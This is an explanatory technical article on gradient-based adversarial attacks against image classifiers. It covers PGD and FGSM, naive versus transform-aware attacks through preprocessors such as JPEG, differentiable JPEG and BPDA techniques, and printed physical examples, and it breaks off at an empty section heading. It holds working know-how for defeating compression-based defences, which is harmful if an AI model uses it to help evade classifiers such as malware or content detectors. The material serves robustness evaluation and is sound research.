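# Projected gradient descent attacks through preprocessing: naive and transform-aware variants, and what each says about robustness

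## How gradient attacks work, and where preprocessing enters

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the usual setting, the attacker takes a photograph that the model labels correctly and adds a pattern that a person would hardly notice. The model then returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers build adversarial examples to study how a model behaves in the worst case, but others might use them to get a malicious file past a malware detector. Most of the strong methods are gradient attacks, which compute how the model's error changes with each input value and then move the input in the direction that increases the error.

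Deployed models seldom receive raw input. A website resizes and compresses a photograph before it reaches a classifier, and a microphone picks up a voice along with the echoes of the room. Some developers also add a cleaning step before the classifier to destroy adversarial patterns. All of these count as *preprocessors*, whether or not they were meant as defences. The same model can score near the top of the scale for robustness when the attacker ignores the preprocessor and near the bottom when the attacker takes it into account.

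### Budgets and robust accuracy

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input with correct label $y$. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that is close to $x$ under some distance function and for which $f(x') \neq y$. This definition is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

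"Close" needs a number. The budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, and two ways of measuring it dominate the literature. For a change $\delta = x' - x$,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L-infinity budget caps the change to every single pixel value and lets the attacker alter all of them at once. An L2 budget caps the overall Euclidean length, so the attacker can spread the change thinly or spend it in one place. The difference is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, a common L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. Moving every value by that much gives a change with L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that researchers often use on the same images. But an L2 budget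 of 0.5 also permits a change of 0.5 to one value, which is sixteen times the L-infinity cap. A robustness figure quoted without its norm and its $\epsilon$ is close to meaningless. (With a preprocessor that resizes images there is also the matter of whether to measure the change before or after it.)

Researchers generally don't think these norms describe real attackers well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-bounded setting highly limited but defend it, arguing that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

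*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Inputs that the model misclassifies even without an attack count as failures.

### From one gradient step to PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear model with weights $w$. Adding $\eta$ to the input changes the output by $w^\top \eta$. If no element of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the largest increase comes from $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ and equals $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. For a fixed $\epsilon$, this increase grows with $n$, so in a large image, pixel changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

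A neural network is not linear, but near $x$ its loss $L$ (the error measure that training minimises) looks roughly like a tangent plane:

$$L(f(x+\delta), y) \approx L(f(x), y) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(f(x), y).$$

The same argument then gives the Fast Gradient Sign Method, FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

This takes one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression, no other change within the budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s and 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. At the same budget, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

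On a deep network the tangent plane soon stops being accurate, so one large step can land somewhere unhelpful. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker

1. picks a random starting point $x^{0}$ inside the ball $B_\epsilon(x)$ of allowed inputs;
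2. steps uphill on the loss and projects the result back into the ball,

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}), y)\big)\Big);$$

3. repeats the second line for a fixed number of steps.

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. For the L-infinity norm, the projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid pixel range. For L2, the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign, and scales the perturbation down to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that.

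The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks. On a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find much better peaks. This conjecture was somewhat optimistic. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many PGD failures to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, an attack that seeks the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that doesn't use gradients. An input is counted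 as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes white-box access, in which the attacker knows the system and its parameters and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send queries, or attack a substitute model and rely on the result carrying over to the target. *Decision-based* attacks need the least information, using only the label the model returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced one that starts from a large change that already fools the model and shrinks it step by step.

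Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluations should assume white-box access by default. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender should assume that the design will leak and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as random numbers drawn afresh at each run. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

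Preprocessing makes the terms "white-box" and "black-box" ambiguous, because an attacker may have all the classifier's weights but know nothing about the compressor in front of it. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates image compression as a defence, calls this attacker black-box even though the attacker has the classifier's gradients. Its grey-box attacker can run the compressor but cannot differentiate through it, and its white-box attacker can do both. In other papers, "white-box" may mean full access to the classifier alone, so readers have to check which parts of the system the term covers.

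### The pipeline and its gradient

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a complete image classifier as a sensor, a preprocessing module and the classifier itself, and says that a realistic attacker has access to the input of the preprocessing module. The preprocessor $t$ converts the user's input $x$ to $z = t(x)$, and the classifier $f$ returns $f(t(x))$. This composition is the *pipeline*. Values before $t$ are in the original space, and values after it are in model space.

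The chain rule gives the pipeline's gradient:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x)), y\big) = J_t(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = t(x)}.$$

$J_t(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output of $t$ with respect to every input. An attacker who ignores $t$ computes $\nabla_z L$ at $z = x$, even though the classifier receives $t(x)$. This gradient also leaves out $J_t(x)$, which might have shrunk or eliminated the chosen direction.

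If $t$ is smooth, automatic differentiation computes the whole product. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that this alone is often enough to defeat a defence of this type. If $t$ has no useful derivative, the attacker can use the real $t$ in the forward pass and a differentiable substitute in the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If $t$ is random, the attacker averages gradients over many draws of $t$, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

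Three different procedures now share the language of "robustness under PGD":

| Procedure | Attacker optimises against | Evaluator tests on |
|---|---|---|
| Naive attack | $f$ | $f(t(\cdot))$ |
| Transform-aware attack | $f(t(\cdot))$ | $f(t(\cdot))$ |
| Bare-model score | $f$ | $f$ |

Räber and colleagues compared naive and aware attacks on a ResNet50, a standard image network, with JPEG compression in front of it. They attacked ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The pipeline classified 70.30% of the images correctly without an attack and 65.68% under naive PGD, which makes JPEG look like an excellent defence. Accuracy fell to 8.72% under PGD that differentiated through a smoothed version of JPEG, and to 5.19% under BPDA with a small trained network as the stand-in. Those runs used ten steps. With 400 steps through the smoothed JPEG, accuracy on a subset of 5,000 images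 was 0.26%. The kind of pipeline stayed the same, so these differences reflect the effort and information behind each attack.

### What a score can bound

The true robust accuracy of the pipeline is the share of inputs for which no allowed change causes an error. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when the bracket holds and 0 when it does not. Then for any attack that returns a change $\delta_A$ within the budget,

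$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x+\delta)) = y\big]\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x+\delta_A)) = y\big]\Big].$$

The left side is the true robust accuracy, and the right side is the accuracy measured under the attack. The inequality holds because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member of the set. So every valid attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. An attack is valid if its change stays within the budget and the evaluator runs the result through the complete pipeline, regardless of how the attacker found the change. A naive attack therefore gives a correct upper bound, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. The 65.68% above, for example, is an upper bound on a quantity that other attacks show to be below 6%.

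A weak attack can overestimate a model's robustness because it misses adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to resist PGD examples and reported 87.3% accuracy without an attack. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same model scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

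Sometimes PGD fails simply because the model is too confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes when a model gives the correct class a probability very near 1, and one CIFAR-10 model in that collection did this so consistently that PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy version of PGD, against 40.22% under the full ensemble. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made ordinary PGD much more effective. Another model had 89.48% accuracy under the same cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the ensemble.

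To establish a lower bound on robustness, an evaluator needs a proof that no allowed change to the input fools the model. Carlini and colleagues point out that existing proofs usually cover only a specific set of test inputs, and that the best unproven defences often have far higher estimated robustness than anyone can certify. Without a proof, a defence is harder to support than to break because, as Athalye and colleagues observe, one working attack is enough to break it, while defending it means ruling out every attack.

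*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) warns that any particular attack is only a tractable substitute for the true worst case, so developers who tune a model against it may improve the model's results on that attack without improving its worst-case robustness. Using gradient-free attacks, the paper reduced the accuracy of several then-recent defences to nearly zero. Even a stronger attack within the perturbation budget can't reveal errors outside it. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that the ball around an input is generally only part of the region where the model should be right, and gives an example of a classifier that is flawless inside the ball but always wrong once the whole region counts.

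Past evaluations suggest that loose bounds are the normal outcome. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference relied on gradients being useless to the attacker (gradient masking), and broke six completely and one in part. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all of the original papers had tried attacks tailored to the defence. They recommend attacking the whole defence, including preprocessing functions whenever possible. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of defences and breaks. It reports that training on adversarial examples has held up, but scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

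A score measured on the bare model does not belong in the inequality, because it is computed from $f(x+\delta)$, whereas the pipeline computes $f(t(x+\delta))$. The score is a valid upper bound on the robustness of $f$, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the robustness of the pipeline.

### Two pixels

A toy classifier with two inputs makes both errors visible. Let

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.46,$$

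where a positive value means a correct answer, and let $t$ replace both pixels by their mean. The input is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The mean is 0.5 as well, so the bare model and the pipeline agree on a score of 0.04, correct by a small margin.

The gradient of $f$ is $(3, -2)$, so to lower the score under an L-infinity budget, a naive attacker subtracts $\epsilon$ from the first pixel and adds $\epsilon$ to the second. Every entry of $J_t$ is one half, so by the chain rule the gradient of the full pipeline is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the aware attacker subtracts $\epsilon$ from both pixels. Both functions are linear, so each step is the exact worst case for the function it targets, and more PGD steps would not improve it.

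| $\epsilon$ | Step | Bare model $f(x')$ | Pipeline $f(t(x'))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | naive $(-0.05, +0.05)$ | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| 0.05 | aware $(-0.05, -0.05)$ | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.03 | naive $(-0.03, +0.03)$ | −0.11 | +0.04 |
| 0.03 | aware $(-0.03, -0.03)$ | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The bare model breaks once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.008, but the pipeline breaks only above 0.04. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the naive attack overstates the pipeline's robustness because its two pixel changes cancel in the mean and leave the score unchanged, even though darkening both pixels would break the pipeline. At $\epsilon = 0.03$, the bare model fails badly, but no change of that size can push the pipeline's score below +0.01. Reporting the bare model's failure as the deployed system's would therefore understate the system's robustness.

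The order reverses if $t$ instead stretches contrast fourfold around mid-grey, so that $t(x) = 0.5 + 4(x - 0.5)$ for each pixel. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, an attack cannot push the bare model's score below +0.015 but can push the pipeline's to −0.06, so testing only the bare model overstates the pipeline's robustness.

The result also depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget, the naive attacker moves along $(-3, +2)$, scaled to length $\epsilon$. These components are unequal, so they no longer cancel completely when the pipeline averages them. The mean falls by about $0.14\epsilon$, against $0.71\epsilon$ for the aware step. The naive attack can therefore break the pipeline, but it needs a budget of about 0.29, while the aware attack needs only 0.057.

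The naive error can be caught easily by plotting attack success against the budget and checking that it eventually reaches 100%, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, since an attacker who may change everything can always succeed. Here the L-infinity naive attack fails that test. Even at $\epsilon = 0.5$, it produces one black pixel and one white one, whose mean is still 0.5. A flat curve like that points to a broken attack. The same plot can't reveal the problem with a bare-model score, because the attack works correctly but targets a system that nobody has deployed.

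## JPEG compression as a defence

JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice. Adversarial perturbations are also hard to notice, so in 2016 and 2017 several research groups tried compressing each image before classifying it, hoping that this would discard the perturbation too. The defence was attractive because it could be added to any classifier and used software that almost every computer already had.

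### The early experiments

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, started from the fact that most image classifiers learn from JPEG files. These files fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and a perturbation will probably push an image out of that part. Recompressing the image might then bring it back, much as projecting a point onto a plane removes whatever sticks out of the plane. They tested this on OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier from 2013, using FGSM and JPEG at quality 75. (Quality settings go up to 100, and lower numbers mean stronger compression.)

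| FGSM budget | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Accuracy on unaltered images was 58%, so JPEG recovered most of the loss at the smallest budget and little of it at the larger ones. A control experiment showed that random noise of the same size did not have this effect. The researchers took the change that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled its values at random and added the result to the attacked image instead. At 1/255, accuracy was then 7%, lower than with no defence. They concluded that JPEG could not protect a classifier by itself, since even their largest perturbations were barely visible. They did not yet understand why it reversed the small ones.

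Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, were more hopeful. They retrained a small network on JPEG images at nine quality levels, which they called vaccination, and had the nine resulting versions vote on nine compressed copies of each input, giving 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with a budget of 0.02 cut the original network's accuracy from 82.88% to 28.97%, while the ensemble scored 79.57% on the same attacked images. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, the ensemble raised accuracy from 27.44% to 82.71%. The gains on German traffic signs were smaller, with accuracy under FGSM at 0.08 rising from 41.00% to 73.37%.

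The DeepFool result is weak evidence for JPEG compression as a defence. On CIFAR-10, compression at quality 100 removed most of the attack's success, even though it discards almost nothing at that setting apart from some colour resolution. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its images sit just past the decision boundary and a slight disturbance can move them back across it. A defence that works against such an attack may fail against slightly larger perturbations.

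Both groups used naive attacks. Das and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the ensemble, but they proposed switching to a different combination of quality levels and did not test an attack that included the compression. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) later named the suppression of high-frequency content (fine detail) as the main reason compression helped. If that is right, an attacker should be able to defeat the defence with coarser patterns, provided the optimisation can find them.

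### What the codec does to a perturbation

JPEG encoding has five steps that matter here.

1. The encoder converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness, for example, is $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$.
2. It averages the colour values over squares of two by two pixels, because people see colour less sharply than brightness.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of eight by eight values.
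4. It applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns. They range from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard, and each weight is called a coefficient.
5. It divides every coefficient $C_{ij}$ by a step size $Q_{ij}$ and rounds to the nearest whole number.

The encoder then packs these whole numbers without further loss. The decoder multiplies them by the step sizes and reverses the other steps, so a coefficient comes back as

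$$\hat{C}_{ij} = Q_{ij}\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}\right).$$

At quality 50, the step size for brightness is 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest one. Both double at quality 25 and halve at quality 75.

Whether a perturbation survives depends on the step size for its pattern. If an attacker changes every pixel in a block by one brightness level out of 255, with signs matching the finest pattern, the coefficient of that pattern moves by about 6.6. In a smooth block the coefficient starts near zero, and at quality 50 it rounds to zero until it passes 49.5, so the attacker needs about 7.5 levels. At quality 75, the attacker needs about 3.8. If the attacker instead brightens every pixel by one level, the flat coefficient moves by 8, which is half a step at quality 50 and enough to change the rounded value in about half of all blocks. These figures are consistent with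 the results of Dziugaite and colleagues, who found good recovery at 1/255 and poor recovery at 5/255, although a real perturbation is spread over many patterns at once.

Rounding also makes the attacker's gradient zero. It is a step function (2.3 and 2.31 both round to 2), so its slope is zero everywhere except at the half-integers, where it jumps and the slope is undefined. Every path from the input pixels to the decoded image passes through a rounding operation, so by the chain rule the Jacobian of the whole codec is zero almost everywhere. A PGD attacker who puts a standard JPEG routine in front of the classifier and differentiates through both gets a gradient of zero, and the image never moves from its starting point. Gradient masking therefore makes the classifier look perfectly robust, even though a large enough change to the pixels can still push a coefficient across a jump and alter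 the decoded image.

### A differentiable JPEG

In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced the rounding step with

$$\mathrm{round}_{\text{approx}}(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) + \big(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\big)^3.$$

At $x = 2.3$, the approximation is $2 + 0.3^3 = 2.027$, close to the true rounded value of 2. Its slope is $3 \times 0.3^2 = 0.27$, whereas true rounding has slope 0. The error is largest at the half-integers, where it reaches 0.125. The other steps are linear or nearly linear, so ordinary automatic differentiation can handle them.

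The slope also makes the gradient larger for patterns that the codec is likely to preserve. It is close to zero when a coefficient is near the middle of its rounding interval and rises towards 0.75 as the coefficient approaches the point where it would round to a different integer. For example, a coefficient of 5 divided by a step size of 99 becomes about 0.05, and the slope is 0.008. With a step size of 16, it becomes 0.31, and the slope is 0.29, nearly forty times as large.

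Shin and Song tested the method on a pretrained ResNet-50 and the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Their attack was iterative FGSM, which resembles PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point. It took ten steps, each one tenth of the perturbation budget, so the total change could not exceed the budget. They used the differentiable version of JPEG only to compute gradients and tested the resulting images with a standard JPEG encoder and decoder.

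For the targeted attack, the target class was 500 places further along in the list of 1,000. The success rates below are for an L-infinity budget of 7/255.

| Gradients computed on | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Classifier with JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble of all four settings | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

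JPEG at quality 25 looks almost unbeatable against the naive attack, which succeeds on only one of 1,000 images (0.1%). The ensemble attack, at the same budget, succeeds on more than two thirds. Shin and Song describe this as a success rate 691 times greater, but the ratio is weak evidence because one more naive success would have halved it. The absolute rates are better evidence. At a budget of 9/255, the ensemble attack reached 82.9% at quality 25 according to the results table (the text has 89.2%, probably with two digits swapped).

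The naive method performed less badly in the untargeted test. With a budget of 1/255, the pipeline at quality 25 classified 52.0% of the images correctly under the naive attack, 27.9% under the ensemble attack and 12.9% under the attack fitted to quality 25. On images that had not been attacked, the defence lowered the classifier's accuracy from 70.7% to 60.2%.

### Overfitting to one quality setting

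One attack succeeds on 64.5% of images at quality 25 but on only 1.3% without compression. JPEG can help the attacker in this way because rounding can enlarge a small change. At quality 25, the flat brightness pattern has a step size of 32, so a coefficient of 15 rounds to zero, while a coefficient of 17 rounds to one step and is decoded as 32. A change that would stay at 2 without JPEG therefore becomes a change of 32. At quality 50, where the step size is 16, and at quality 75, both 15 and 17 are decoded as 16, so the attacker's change disappears.

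An optimiser run against only one set of step sizes can fill an image with such near-threshold changes. The loss rises quickly, but the result depends on the rounding points of that one setting, and even neighbouring settings break it. At 9/255, a targeted attack fitted to quality 75 succeeded on 94.6% of images at quality 75, 6.0% at quality 50 and 0.7% at quality 25.

Shin and Song's remedy was to attack four versions of the model together, three with JPEG at different qualities and one without. Simply adding the four gradients would let the attack keep improving on versions that it had already beaten. For the untargeted attack, they therefore weighted the gradient of version $i$, with loss $L_i$, by

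$$w_i = 1 - \frac{e^{L_i}}{\sum_j e^{L_j}}.$$

For instance, if the four losses are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the weights are about 0.98, 0.96, 0.89 and 0.18. The model already badly misclassifies the version with a loss of 4, so that version has little influence on the next step, which mostly targets the versions where the attack has been less successful.

Covering several settings weakened the untargeted attack, as the figures of 27.9% and 12.9% show. In the targeted test, though, the ensemble did slightly better at quality 25 than the attack made for quality 25. Shin and Song tested only the qualities included in the ensemble, so their experiment does not show how well the images would do at, say, quality 35, which matters for Das and colleagues' plan of switching quality levels. They also did not attack a network retrained on compressed images. But they did show that one image can succeed at several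 settings, which removes most of the reason to expect safety from changing the setting.

Later work improved the approximation and looked for ways to handle an unknown quality setting with less computation. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that matches the real codec's output more closely than the best earlier one. Its PSNR, a logarithmic score of how alike two images are, is higher by 3.47 decibels on average and by 9.51 at strong compression, which cuts the squared error to less than half and to about a ninth, respectively. Attackers of social networks must also estimate which quality the platform uses, and *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) does this from data.

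*Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, 2025) combined a differentiable JPEG with constrained optimisation, which searches for a small successful change instead of using up a fixed budget. Such changes are usually less visible but also easier to destroy. The main obstacle was still overfitting to a single JPEG quality, as it had been for Shin and Song eight years earlier. In a white-box test with one fixed quality in the approximation, the attack succeeded 66.4% of the time at quality 80 but only 13.1% at quality 70 and 11.5% at quality 90. When the attack also searched for the right quality, which needs one query to the target per image, success was between 64% and 67% at all three. The average distortion rose from about 0.07 to 0.12, so some of the improvement may come from larger changes.

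### Perturbations that protect photographs

In all of these experiments the defender uses JPEG compression, but in *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compression works against the person who needs protection. DreamBooth adapts an image generator to one person's face from four to eight photographs, and people have used such tools to make deepfakes without consent. A protective perturbation, added before the photographs go online, is meant to spoil the adaptation. Social networks then compress the photographs, which may remove the protection before anyone downloads them.

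Fardin and colleagues use PGD with a budget of 8/255 to increase the generator's denoising loss, which is its error when reconstructing a noisy image. Their JPEG layer rounds exactly in the forward pass and treats rounding as having slope 1 in the backward pass. This straight-through estimator is equivalent to BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. Most of the random transformations in training include JPEG, alone or with blurring, flipping or cropping. The minimum JPEG quality falls from 95 to 50 over the first 100 of 200 steps, because strong compression at the start made the gradients too noisy.

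The straight-through approximation of rounding is cruder than Shin and Song's cubic approximation. In the backward pass, the division and multiplication by the step size cancel, so the gradient for a brightness pattern is the same size whether the codec keeps that pattern or deletes it. The attack can still find patterns that survive compression, but only because it computes the loss on the compressed image.

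The evidence for the method is thin so far. Fardin and colleagues report higher denoising loss than PhotoGuard, an earlier protection method, at all nine qualities they tested, with a mean gain of about 0.12. But they used only four photographs and did not test whether DreamBooth would fail on the results. The standard deviations are between about 0.05 and 0.18, and at five of the nine qualities the photographs protected by PhotoGuard scored lower than unprotected ones. Compression may have erased PhotoGuard's effect, or the measure may be noisy. The claim that this is the first work to make perturbations survive JPEG by sending gradients through the codec is wrong, since Shin and Song did so in 2017. Even among methods for protecting faces, *GAP-Diff* had already trained through a simulation of JPEG and other preprocessing in 2025.

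### When a differentiable JPEG is not enough

A good approximation doesn't guarantee a successful attack. *Control Your View* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attacks learned codecs, which compress images with neural networks. Such codecs can also serve as defences, and Räber and colleagues describe them as a hoped-for improvement on JPEG's modest gains. In the attack, a small change to one photograph makes the codec reconstruct a completely different one. This is much harder than causing a wrong label because the attacker has to control every pixel of the output. It took up to 40,000 PGD steps even with no defence in place.

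Liang and colleagues then applied ordinary JPEG compression at quality 90 before four learned codecs. The table gives the PSNR, in decibels, between the reconstruction and the attacker's target image, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack. The attack budget was 0.10 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Learned codec | No JPEG | JPEG, naive attack | JPEG, aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LALIC | 23.2 | 12.2 | 19.9 |
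| HiFi-VRIC | 21.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 |
| DCAE | 20.1 | 12.2 | 15.0 |
| CCA | 18.1 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

Even this mild compression stopped the naive attack completely. Including a differentiable JPEG in the optimisation restored most of the effect on LALIC and some of it on HiFi-VRIC, but Liang and colleagues count the attacks on DCAE and CCA as failures. They suspect that the codec's architecture matters. It is too early to call those two pipelines robust, because they tested one attack with one approximation and one random seed, and CCA was already the hardest of the four to manipulate without JPEG. The result does show that a transform-aware attack may fail for reasons other than a missing gradient, and that JPEG can be a real obstacle when the attacker needs very precise control.

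### Attacks that come after compression

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) make the seemingly opposite claim in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that compression makes classifiers easier to attack, but they use a different threat model. Their attacker alters the image after compression, so the classifier computes $f(t(x) + \eta)$ instead of $f(t(x + \delta))$. The budget applies in model space, the perturbation reaches the classifier intact, and the attacker needs no gradient through JPEG. An outsider who uploads a photograph to a website that compresses it cannot do this. The attack requires either access to the system between the codec and the classifier, or a classifier that accepts an edited copy of a compressed image without compressing it again.

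The order of compression and attack makes a large difference. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Evans and colleagues report 8.46% accuracy when FGSM follows JPEG. When FGSM comes first, the later compression raises accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%. They attribute the gap to "decision space reduction", meaning that compression shrinks the region around an image in which the classifier is correct. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that JPEG damages the perturbation when the naive attack comes first, but a perturbation added after compression reaches the classifier intact.

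Some direct evidence suggests that the region shrinks. Evans and colleagues tested points near 100 correctly classified images and found that the share with the right label fell as compression became stronger. But they perturbed each image before compressing it, which is not the order their attacker uses.

Their comparisons of attack strength are also difficult to interpret. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 9.67% under ordinary PGD and 0.98% under PGD after JPEG. The paper describes the budgets as identical, but its default settings are 2/255 and five steps for ordinary PGD, and about 5/255 and ten steps for PGD after JPEG. The difference is smaller where the budgets match. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.02 was 42.1% without compression and 38.2% with it. For a model trained to resist attacks, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 41.24% without JPEG and 36.74% with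 it. Compression lowers accuracy even without an attack, so part of these gaps may come from compression alone.

Shin and Song's figures, as a rough check, show no amplification for an attacker who has to act before the codec. At 1/255, the untargeted attack on the bare classifier left 1.6% accuracy, while the attack fitted to quality 25 left 12.9% on the pipeline with JPEG at that quality. At 3/255, the corresponding figures were 0.2% for the bare classifier and 0.6% for the pipeline at quality 50. The pipeline figures are upper bounds from a ten-step attack with an approximate gradient, so a stronger attack could close the gap or reverse it.

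## Printed photographs and three-dimensional objects

Printing a picture and photographing it acts as a preprocessor $t$, but unlike a JPEG encoder, it isn't a program that an attacker can run and inspect step by step. The printer shifts the colours, the room light falls unevenly on the paper, the lens blurs the image and the sensor adds noise. The picture then reaches the classifier slightly rotated, rescaled and misaligned with the original file. As a result, $t$ changes from one photograph to the next and has no exact formula to differentiate.

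### Photographs of printed examples

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether ordinary adversarial examples survive being printed and photographed. They attacked Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, and printed clean and attacked pictures side by side on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight on. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to correct the perspective and crop the individual pictures. Each experiment used 102 images.

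They compared FGSM with iterative FGSM and with an iterative attack that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. To measure survival, they took the images that the model classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked. The destruction rate is the share of these images that the model classified correctly again in the photograph. These are the results at an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

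| Attack | Accuracy on digital files | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class attack was the strongest on the digital files but the weakest on printed photographs. Accuracy on photographs of clean images was between 71% and 80%, and against that baseline the least-likely-class attack had lost most of its effect, while FGSM had lost very little. At 4/255, the least-likely-class attack had almost no effect on paper, with 75.8% accuracy compared with 76.8% for clean photographs.

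Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler patterns, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget in one direction, whereas an iterative attack can reverse earlier changes and leave many pixels well short of the limit. A further test, limited to images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence, supports this explanation. FGSM's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but the rates for the iterative attacks rose to 60.0% and 87.5%. The iterative attacks' high digital confidence apparently came from precise pixel adjustments that the printer and camera then erased.

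In simulations on 1,000 images, changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and iterative FGSM. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of the iterative FGSM examples.

None of these attacks accounted for the printer or camera, so Kurakin and colleagues described the success rates as a lower bound on what a more specialised attacker could achieve.

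### The stop-sign dispute

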